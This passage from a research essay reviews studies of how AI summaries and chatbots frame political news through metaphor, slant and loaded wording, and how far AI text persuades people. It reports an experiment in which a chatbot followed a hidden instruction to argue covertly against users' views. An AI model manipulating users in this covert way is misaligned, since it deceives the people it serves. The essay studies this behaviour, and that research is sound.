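A much larger audit tested products that people use now. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, opened 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They triggered each browser's own summary feature and collected the summaries in February and March 2026. AI classifiers then rated the articles and summaries on the same scales.

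The main finding is that summaries often soften the news. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% got a less angry summary, while only 2% of those without anger got an angry one. Of the ideologically slanted articles, 31% got a more neutral summary.

Percentages like these can mislead, for the reason Shanks gave about tests of awareness. Some articles only look angry because the classifier made a mistake, and their summaries will tend to look calmer even if nothing changed. It is safer to compare all the articles with all the summaries:

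| Share of texts with | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ideological slant | 60.8% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| No anger | 40.5% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| No fear | 22.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Very engaging writing | 16.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 7.0% |

The drop in anger is well supported, but the drop in slant depends heavily on the browser. About 18% of the articles leaned right, as did about 18% of Comet's summaries. Edge's summaries were more neutral than the originals for 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the differences must come from their models or instructions. Some of the general softening could still be due to length, because a shorter text has fewer words that a classifier could detect as angry.

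The last row is the closest the audit comes to measuring metaphor. To get the top rating for engagement, a text had to be vividly written and use colourful language, and 78% of the articles with that rating got a less engaging summary. Fresh metaphors presumably disappear with the other colourful language, but worn ones such as "fighting inflation" may survive because they don't seem colourful.

Summaries can also add fear. On immigration, 22% of the articles that expressed no fear got a summary that did, while 17% of the articles that expressed fear got a summary that expressed less. For crime, the figures were 18% and 17%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but on most other topics summaries reduced fear much more often than they added it.

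Xia and colleagues read 70 articles whose summaries were more fearful than the originals in all three browsers. The summaries usually kept a threat or a criticism but dropped the hedging around it. For example, an article that described a contested Democratic primary with some nuance was summarised with words such as "flashpoint", "conflict" and "tension". The researchers recorded this as added fear, but "flashpoint" is also a metaphor, taken from the temperature at which a vapour catches fire. Summaries may use such metaphors because one vivid noun can replace several paragraphs about a disagreement.

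The audit also bears on the fourth car-theft summary, which named no speaker. In a sample of 880 summary sentences, a human annotator found 51 that credited a statement or action to the wrong people. That is about 6% of sentences, or more than one error for every two summaries. Typically, the summary merged two sources, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". This differs from leaving a metaphor uncredited, and the researchers didn't separate figurative statements from others. But if summaries often confuse who said what, they probably also confuse who used a metaphor.

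### Is there a pull towards the centre?

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, January 2026) reported that summaries by nine models drift towards centrist wording. The study used 1,000 news articles with reference labels of left, centre or right, in equal shares. Each model wrote four short summaries of every article: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then judged the slant of each summary.

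Some models were much better than others at slanting a summary on request. When Grok 4 was asked for left-leaning summaries, Gemini classified 95% of them as left-leaning, and it classified 83% of the requested right-leaning summaries as right-leaning. The figures were 89% and about 60% for GPT-5, and 12% and 7% for Qwen 3, a small open-weight model. Nearly all the summaries that lacked the requested slant were classified as centrist rather than as leaning the opposite way.

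This shows that many models are reluctant or unable to write slanted text when asked, though it isn't clear which. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this largely to safety training, but they didn't compare models with and without it, and some of the least responsive models were small and may just follow instructions poorly.

The evidence that the models also moderate slanted articles without being asked is thin. Faithful summaries matched the label of their source only 38% to 44% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, but this could reflect how the judge labels articles. In another part of the study, even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the reference label to just 48% of the full articles, and all the commercial models, including the judge, leaned towards calling articles centrist. A judge that labels most of the originals centrist will label faithful summaries of them centrist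 too. The browser audit is better evidence of moderation because it applied the same classifier to the article and the summary.

Centrist wording can contain as many metaphors as partisan wording. Politicians of both American parties have talked about a war on drugs, so the phrase doesn't mark a text as left or right. A model that avoids partisan language could still rely on metaphors both parties share, and readers are least likely to encounter competing frames for those.

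Asking an AI system for plain language may not remove metaphors. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had the model Command R+ rewrite metaphorical sentences literally, but some of the rewrites still contained metaphors. In one, "muse" had become "model". The researchers noticed this while looking through sentence pairs that another AI system had misjudged after the rewriting, so this finding doesn't show how common the problem is.

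### Do different models choose the same metaphor?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competing chatbots may favour similar metaphors, in which case people who use several of them would not get rival frames. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Plotted by similarity of meaning, the 1,250 answers formed two groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

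Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the two groups. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to:

| Time is | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| a river | 80.5% |
| a sculptor | 18.4% |
| a pickpocket | 16.4% |
| a weaver | 13.6% |
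| a fire | 6.0% |
| a currency | 4.1% |

The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The weaver comes fourth. In a larger set of answers from 43 open-weight models, which the original team supplied, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was only 3.3%. The plot was misleading because it reduced the answers to two dimensions, and in the new data such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

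The critics rejected the description but found at least as much agreement on the favourite metaphor. They also calculated the effective number of metaphors, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of answers that used metaphor i. This is the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same spread, so it is 2 when two metaphors each have half the answers. It was 1.86 among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor.

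This result may not apply to politics, for three reasons. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and none of the twelve was a policy issue. Also, nobody asked people the same question for comparison, and most English speakers might also compare time to a river.

The third reason is that the metaphor a model supplies on request can differ from the metaphors in ordinary prose. Lakoff and Johnson's everyday metaphor for time was money, yet in the table only 4.1% of the answers called time a currency. When asked for a metaphor, a model evidently supplies a literary one. To learn whether models converge on a metaphor for inflation, researchers would have to ask them to explain inflation and see which metaphors they use.

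The favourite also isn't fixed, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Someone with access to a model's internal workings can also change its output by adjusting them. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of several open-weight models that separates metaphorical from literal text, and adjusting this pattern changed what the models wrote. The study used simple English examples and couldn't test the leading closed models. The pattern concerns how metaphorical a text is rather than which metaphor it uses, so an operator who wanted a model to describe crime as a beast would still have to ask for that metaphor.

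### When the user supplies the loaded words

In a conversation, the person asking usually sets the first frame. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested how far the answers of seven open-weight and three closed models follow that frame. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

The part on contested terminology used pairs of questions about the same policy, worded in the vocabulary of opposite camps. In one pair, the first question was whether the UK should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". The second replaced these terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models answered on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and in up to 50 words of their own. Three of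 the tested open-weight models then placed these written answers on a five-point scale.

On average, the answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points, in the direction of the user's vocabulary. The researchers also counted reversals, in which the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. These happened in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Both averages combine two quite different ways of answering. The shifts below are averages of the results for individual models:

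| | Multiple choice | Own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift, open-weight models | 1.10 points | 0.66 points |
| Shift, closed models | 0.51 points | 0.31 points |
| Reversals, open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Reversals, closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The right-hand column is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot about politics rarely request a number from 1 to 5. In that column, closed models switched sides in about one in 80 pairs. The multiple-choice figure for closed models comes mostly from one system, GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in 0.9% at most. None of the three is its developer's strongest model.

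The shift is well supported. It went in the predicted direction for all ten models in both formats, and the researchers had registered the prediction in advance. The reversal rate is less certain, at least for answers in the models' own words. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of the three judges was used.

Loaded terms moved the answers most on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and least on immigration (0.28). The immigration result is a little surprising, because so much of the research on human readers concerns "illegal" and "undocumented" immigrants. Perhaps developers have trained their models most heavily on the most familiar controversy, but the study can't show that.

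These terms are contested labels, and some also include claims about events. "Unprovoked" includes a claim about how the war began, so its use in a question can justify a different answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that models respond to politically loaded wording.

In another part of the study, the questions had a whole assumption built in, and the shift was larger, at 1.14 points. One was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" and the other was about how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. But a model that answers each question as asked will give two different explanations, and neither shows what it would have written about immigration policy.

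A metaphor falls somewhere between a label and an assumption. "How should the city fight the plague of shoplifting?" differs from a plain question by two or three words, as the labels do, but it also implies that shoplifting spreads by contagion. Its effect on the answer might also fall between the two. This is only a guess, because a model may treat a familiar metaphor as a figure of speech and ignore it, while it can hardly ignore a false assumption.

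The 0.74 points describe the model's answers, and how much such an answer moves its reader is a different matter.

### Questions with a correct answer

Political questions rarely have a single correct answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing nine open models on tasks in law, medicine, finance and robotics, where the facts determine the answer.

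In one of their cases, a person wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court after the local shop closed, but doesn't know whom to name. The correct legal category is courts. The researchers asked whether this was a courts question and whether it was a consumer question, and they also used the wording "not a courts question, correct?" In some versions they added a reason for choosing one of the categories, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop. They built 54,756 questions from 756 cases in this way.

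Models that did well on individual questions often failed to answer every version of the same case correctly, but even fairly rare errors can produce a near-zero score on whole cases. Each case in law, medicine and finance has at least 54 yes-or-no versions, and a model that got 95% of them right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time.

Even so, the benchmark, unlike POLI-SHIFT, supports the point that a model has made an error if the wording changes its answer to a question that the facts settle. It would be harder to call it an error when a chatbot recommends more police to somebody who calls crime a beast, since reasonable people disagree about policing. None of the manipulations in *Framing QA* was a metaphor.

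### The beast and the virus, given to a model

The obvious experiment is to show a model both versions of the Addison crime report, one calling crime a beast and the other a virus, and compare the policies it recommends. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* includes an illustrative diagram of roughly this, in which the beast metaphor leads a model towards jails and control and the virus metaphor leads it towards jobs and schools. The paper's experiments are about how metaphors in training data help harmful behaviour spread from one subject to another, and they don't measure how often either metaphor changes a recommendation about crime.

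A proper test would be cheap, because a model can answer thousands of times and there are no participants to pay. Researchers would need to include a neutral version of the report and decide in advance how to code neighbourhood watches, as they would in a new experiment on people.

Such a test would also need a different city and different metaphors from the Addison experiments. Those experiments have been famous for 15 years, and the training data of current models very likely includes accounts of them. A model that recognises the report might reproduce the published result from memory, or adjust its answer to avoid it. Researchers could describe falling school attendance as a leak in one version and a drought in another, after asking people what each metaphor suggests to them.

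### More metaphors than before, or fewer?

Whether AI summaries expose readers to a metaphor more often than the articles do depends on how often the summaries drop it and how often they add it, though the two rates don't count equally.

Suppose 10% of articles about crime use a beast metaphor and summaries keep it half the time, so that 5% of all summaries contain a metaphor kept from the original. If summaries also add the metaphor to 2% of the other articles, that is another 1.8% of all summaries, and the total of 6.8% is lower than the 10% in the articles. If they add it to 6% of the others, the total is 10.4%, slightly higher than in the articles. Most articles never had the metaphor, so adding it to a small share of them can offset dropping it from a large share of the articles that did.

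The browser audit suggests that summaries drop a good deal of vivid language, and the "flashpoint" example shows that they can also add some. My best guess is that summaries reduce exposure to fresh metaphors and have little effect on familiar ones.

 That is an inference from measures of engagement and fear, and no one has checked it by counting metaphors.

When a model writes an explainer or opinion piece from scratch, there is no source text to compare it with. It would have to be compared with what journalists write about the same events, issue by issue, and nobody appears to have done this for political metaphors. Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot repeats a metaphor from the user's question either. POLI-SHIFT recorded which side an answer took, but a model could repeat the user's "plague" in every sentence without changing sides.

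## How much can AI persuasion move opinion, and how much of that could be metaphor?

Many experiments have tested whether AI text, usually written to persuade, changes people's minds. None of those described here compared versions of the same AI text with and without metaphors. They show how much AI text in general can move opinion, so metaphor's share of that effect has to be inferred.

### The same case, made openly and in passing

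In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

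| | Eight weeks of covert arguing | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The 21 points are also more than the 14 the bell-curve rule would give for a shift of 0.36, perhaps because they come from a single question on which the researchers counted neutral answers as opposition.

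Covert arguing had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Among people who received an argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats had offered few (1.87 against 0.78), but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgets is probably a weak argument.

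The comparison also favours the open conversation because people gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas they could have encountered a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity to encounter a covert argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10. But being in that group depended on what people did during the experiment, so the figure is only suggestive.

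In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to take either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a slanted chatbot can noticeably shift attitudes without an open debate, provided that people discuss the subject with it.

A metaphor takes fewer words than an argument and fits into almost any answer about its subject, but users only see it if that subject comes up. On the experimental platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%.

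### Why open persuasion works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes AI persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so a "point" here is a step on that scale, not a percentage of voters.

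The models received one of eight instructions, none of which asked for metaphors. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others asked for stories, for facts and evidence, or for moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing, probably the closest of the eight to metaphorical framing, did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

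Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across experimental conditions. Claims were often less accurate when there were more of them. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A later experiment compared AI with people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The effects below are again on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about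 a neutral topic:

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | – | about 9.7 |
| AI | – | 13 to 14 |

AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that used to collect for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

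The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness with an R² of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.75 for the number of *accurate* claims.

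That may explain why earlier studies found no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an average difference of 0.02 between AI and human persuaders, on a scale equivalent to Cohen's d, though results varied widely. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested short messages on 4,829 people and found that AI text moved support for policies such as a carbon tax about as much as laypeople's messages did. Short messages leave little room for AI's advantage if it comes from making many claims.

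*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a 2024 survey experiment with 25,982 Americans and 24 models, found that increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Neither study compared metaphorical and literal versions of the same message.

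Opinions on familiar political choices are harder to shift than opinions on single policies. Conversations of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

Most people read AI text about politics rather than debate with it, so the effect of a message may be more relevant than the effect of a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message moved readers by about 7 points and that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, but Argyle et al. (2025) found little extra effect from interaction. The messages in these studies argued for a position, which a news summary normally doesn't do.

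### Summaries with a slant

The closest test of AI framing used history instead of news. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries were all factually accurate and came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote them with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no instruction about slant. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

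| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Nobody had asked for a slant in the second row's study, so its result is good evidence that a model's tendencies can move opinion without anyone intending it, but not that metaphor is responsible. Two accurate summaries of a strike can differ in which facts they include, whom they quote and how much space they give to the strikers' grievances. In the terms used for human-written text, these differences are closer to a concept-level frame than to a word-level one, and the d of 0.14 is also nearer to the concept-level average. The study covered only two events and one model, which is now old.

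AI summaries in search results can have similar effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. The AI summary on the page emphasised either benefits or harms, and a control group saw no summary. The effects, in Cohen's d, were:

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
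| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 | −0.23 |

The paper's abstract reports that policy support moved towards the summary's position. The summaries of harms had this effect, but the effect of the summaries of benefits was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant (p = .097), so these results don't show that harms persuade better. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to policy support. As with metaphors, opinions about an issue seem to move more easily than opinions about what the government should do.

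Here too the researchers varied the content. A reader who learns about a health risk has a reason to want regulation, whatever words describe the risk.

A shopping experiment by Alessa and colleagues, cited earlier, found a much larger effect. Seventy people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 52% of those who read the original reviews would buy the product, compared with 84% of those who read the summaries. The study was small, and its readers had no reason to doubt the summaries and no prior opinion of the products, so it is weak evidence about persuasion on crime or immigration.

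### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI system can also suggest words to people while they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about social media's effect on society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from a model that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who saw the suggestions were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the model, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

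*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. The same material had less effect when presented as ordinary text, so seeing the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Most participants didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote didn't help.

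These effects look far larger than the effect of eight weeks of covert arguing, but everyone in the writing experiments had to think about the chosen subject for several minutes.

Autocomplete could easily introduce a metaphor into someone's writing. A person who types "Shoplifting in this town is" might be offered "spreading like a disease" and, by accepting it, make the metaphor part of their own wording. We don't know whether this would affect their view of shoplifting more than reading the phrase in an article, because these experiments varied the assistants' arguments, not their metaphors.

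### How much of the effect could be metaphor?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model writes the same political text with and without metaphors and readers then say which policy they want. The closest evidence is the meta-analysis of human-written texts, where a few metaphorical words shifted attitudes by d = 0.03, about a twelfth of the effect of one open conversation about basic income.

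It is also almost equal to the covert effect, 0.034, but this is a coincidence. The covert figure averages in the 40% of people who saw no mention of basic income, while everyone in the metaphor experiments was shown the text.

After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI's remaining advantage over human persuaders was 0.9 points out of 100, though the data were compatible with anything from −1.1 to 3.0. Any other differences between the AI and human text, including differences in metaphor, therefore probably added no more than about 3 points.

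Metaphors could have a larger effect than this comparison shows, because people use them too, and if both sides used them equally, their effect would cancel out. Their effect also need not fit within the 11% of variation that the number of claims leaves unexplained (R² = 0.89). That R² describes only why some persuaders did better than others, so it would not reflect a technique they all used equally, however well it worked. A metaphor can also be part of a claim. "The city is haemorrhaging jobs, with 4,000 lost since March" counts as one fact-checkable claim, and the study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the metaphor.

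Still, all the available evidence suggests that metaphor accounts for a modest share of AI persuasion, so the 21-point result is a poor guide to how much a model could move opinion by calling crime a beast.

### The argument from scale

People usually worry about metaphors in AI text because a small effect can matter if enough people experience it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likewise argues that one biased model behind a writing assistant could sway a whole population's position on a policy if many people use it.

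The average shift in opinion is the share of voters who see the frame multiplied by its effect on them. These two numbers roughly match the two steps of persuasion in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which people must receive a message and then accept it.

If 20% of voters see a one-sided metaphorical frame, and it shifts support among them by 1.2 percentage points, the average shift across all voters is 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 points. In a referendum with 10 million voters, 24,000 people would change sides, and the gap between yes and no would change by 48,000 votes. That is enough to reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%, but very few referendums are that close.

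Each part of this rests on an assumption:

- The 20% is invented for illustration.
- The 1.2 points are the meta-analysis's estimate for attitudes in general, with support near 50%.
- Without AI, these voters would have read neutral wording.
- They see no rival frame.
- The effect lasts until they vote.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a good deal:

| Case | Share who see the frame | Effect on them | Average shift |
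| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 20% | 1.2 points | 0.24 points |
| Every voter sees the frame | 100% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Only a seventh of the effect is left at the vote | 20% | 0.17 points | 0.03 points |
| Only chatbot conversations about immigration count, and 30% use the metaphor | 6% | 1.2 points | 0.08 points |
| The whole text is slanted, with d = 0.14 as in the history study | 20% | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |

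The second row shows that a larger audience increases the number of people who change their minds, but can't raise the average shift across the population above the average shift among readers. If a metaphor moves its readers by 1.2 points on average, then even if everyone in the country reads it, national opinion will move by 1.2 points, not 5.

The immigration row assumes that 0.3% of conversations concern immigration, the share Velez and colleagues recorded. Someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks has 80, and the chance that at least one concerns immigration is 1 − 0.997⁸⁰, or about 21%. The real share of users is probably lower, because some people will return to the subject and others will never raise it. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, so the same calculation gives about 77% of users. A chatbot's metaphor for inflation could therefore reach many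 more people than one for immigration. Search results and news summaries could reach more people on either subject, since they don't depend on anyone starting a conversation about it.

### What could make the shift larger

The most common reason for expecting larger effects is repetition. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the history study, calls the effects modest but suggests that they could compound with frequent use. The basic-income experiment gives little support to this idea. Its participants answered a question about the policy in seven weekly surveys, and the covert group showed no detectable effect in any survey and no upward trend. But many participants had seen few or no arguments by then, so the experiment barely tested heavy repetition.

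Personal tailoring seems to add little. Giving a model information about the user increased persuasion by 0.43 points out of 100 in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and by less than 1 point with every method they tried. Argyle et al. also found little benefit. A chatbot might instead tailor its wording by following the user's, since the answers that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues studied shifted towards the vocabulary of the question. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that this would not harden opinions, because chatbots told to strengthen people's views had no detectable effect, while chatbots told to weaken those views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days.

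Having a single supplier matters because it makes everyone's small shift in opinion go in the same direction, though it doesn't make the metaphor more persuasive to any one person. If ten equally popular suppliers each favoured one of two opposite metaphors at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the net effect would on average be about a quarter of what a single supplier could produce.

Trust could also strengthen the effect. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of harms moved policy support more among people who trusted AI. In the basic-income study, the covert effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 versus 0.021), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

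### What could make the shift smaller

Rival frames can cancel one another, and persuasive effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. For the starting case above to happen, the reader would have to see the metaphor shortly before voting or keep seeing it.

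Many people won't read the text at all. Most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. The psychologist David Rand, who worked on the experiments with presidential candidates, likewise says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade people only if they engage with them. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. And if AI summaries soften the news, as Xia and colleagues found, some readers will meet fewer loaded frames than in the original articles.

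A metaphor can also backfire. Ervas et al. (2026) tested metaphors in arguments that appeal to what most people believe, and found that fresh, negative ones made readers less willing to accept the conclusion as logical. In the chatbot experiment, users in the covert arguing group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they didn't use it measurably less during the experiment.

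A company that wanted to steer opinion would therefore have a commercial reason to hold back, because users who noticed might leave. That reason is probably weaker for metaphors than for arguments, since people seldom think a metaphor has influenced them.

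## Can metaphors in AI output be detected and counted?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that 20% of voters see a one-sided metaphorical frame, because nobody has measured the real share. To measure it, researchers would have to count metaphors in thousands of AI summaries and answers, using rules that a second team could apply with the same result. Linguists have such rules for single words, but looser ones for whole stories. Language models can apply both, but they make enough mistakes to distort the count of anything rare.

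### One sentence, word by word

The standard rules for single words are called MIPVU, after a metaphor identification procedure that researchers at VU University Amsterdam extended. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, set them out as a manual. (Gerard Steen also led the Dutch crime experiments.) For each word, a coder takes four steps:

1. Work out what the word means in this text.
2. Look in a general dictionary for a more basic meaning, which is one that is more concrete, specific and human-oriented.
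3. Check that the two meanings are distinct, usually by seeing whether the dictionary numbers them separately.
4. Ask whether the meaning in the text resembles the basic one.

The coder marks a word as metaphorical if it has a distinct basic meaning that resembles its meaning in context, as "pouring" and "pressure" do in "Migrants are pouring into the city and putting pressure on its schools."

| Word | Meaning here | More basic meaning | Metaphorical? |
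| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pouring | arriving in large numbers | flowing, as water does | Yes |
| into | to the inside of a place | the same | No |
| putting | causing | moving an object somewhere | Yes |
| pressure | demands that are hard to meet | physical force against something | Yes |
| on | affecting | touching a surface | Yes |

The other seven words are literal. The coder normally has to compare a word with uses that have the same grammar. "Pouring" has no object here, so the coder compares it with rain pouring down a window rather than with a waiter pouring tea.

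Four of the twelve words are metaphorical, but only two of them matter politically. "Pouring" treats migrants as water, and "pressure" treats the schools as something that might give way. The other two, "putting" and "on", are everyday metaphors that no editor would object to. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010) applied the procedure to about 190,000 words of British English in *Metaphor in usage* and marked roughly one word in seven and a half as metaphorical. In news the share was 16.4%, or about 33 words in a 200-word summary.

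That total gives almost no information about frames, because it would stay the same if a summary changed "beast" to "virus". The procedure also doesn't identify the source domain. Analysts can use it to mark "pouring" as metaphorical, but they must decide separately that the metaphor is about water.

### When is a metaphor dead?

Steen and colleagues mark words that could be metaphorical for an idealised speaker who knows the dictionary. A coder leaves "ardent supporter" unmarked because modern dictionaries give only the emotional meaning of "ardent", which once also described heat. The coder marks "pouring" in "migrants are pouring in" because the word still has a literal meaning as well as a figurative one, even though many readers probably don't think of water at all. Steen and colleagues accept this and make no claim about what anyone actually thinks.

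When the context doesn't settle whether a word is metaphorical, the manual's rule is "When In Doubt, Leave It In". That suits a linguist who wants every candidate, but someone publishing a chatbot's rate of metaphor use would have to report the doubtful cases separately. Otherwise, the rate would partly reflect how lenient the coders were.

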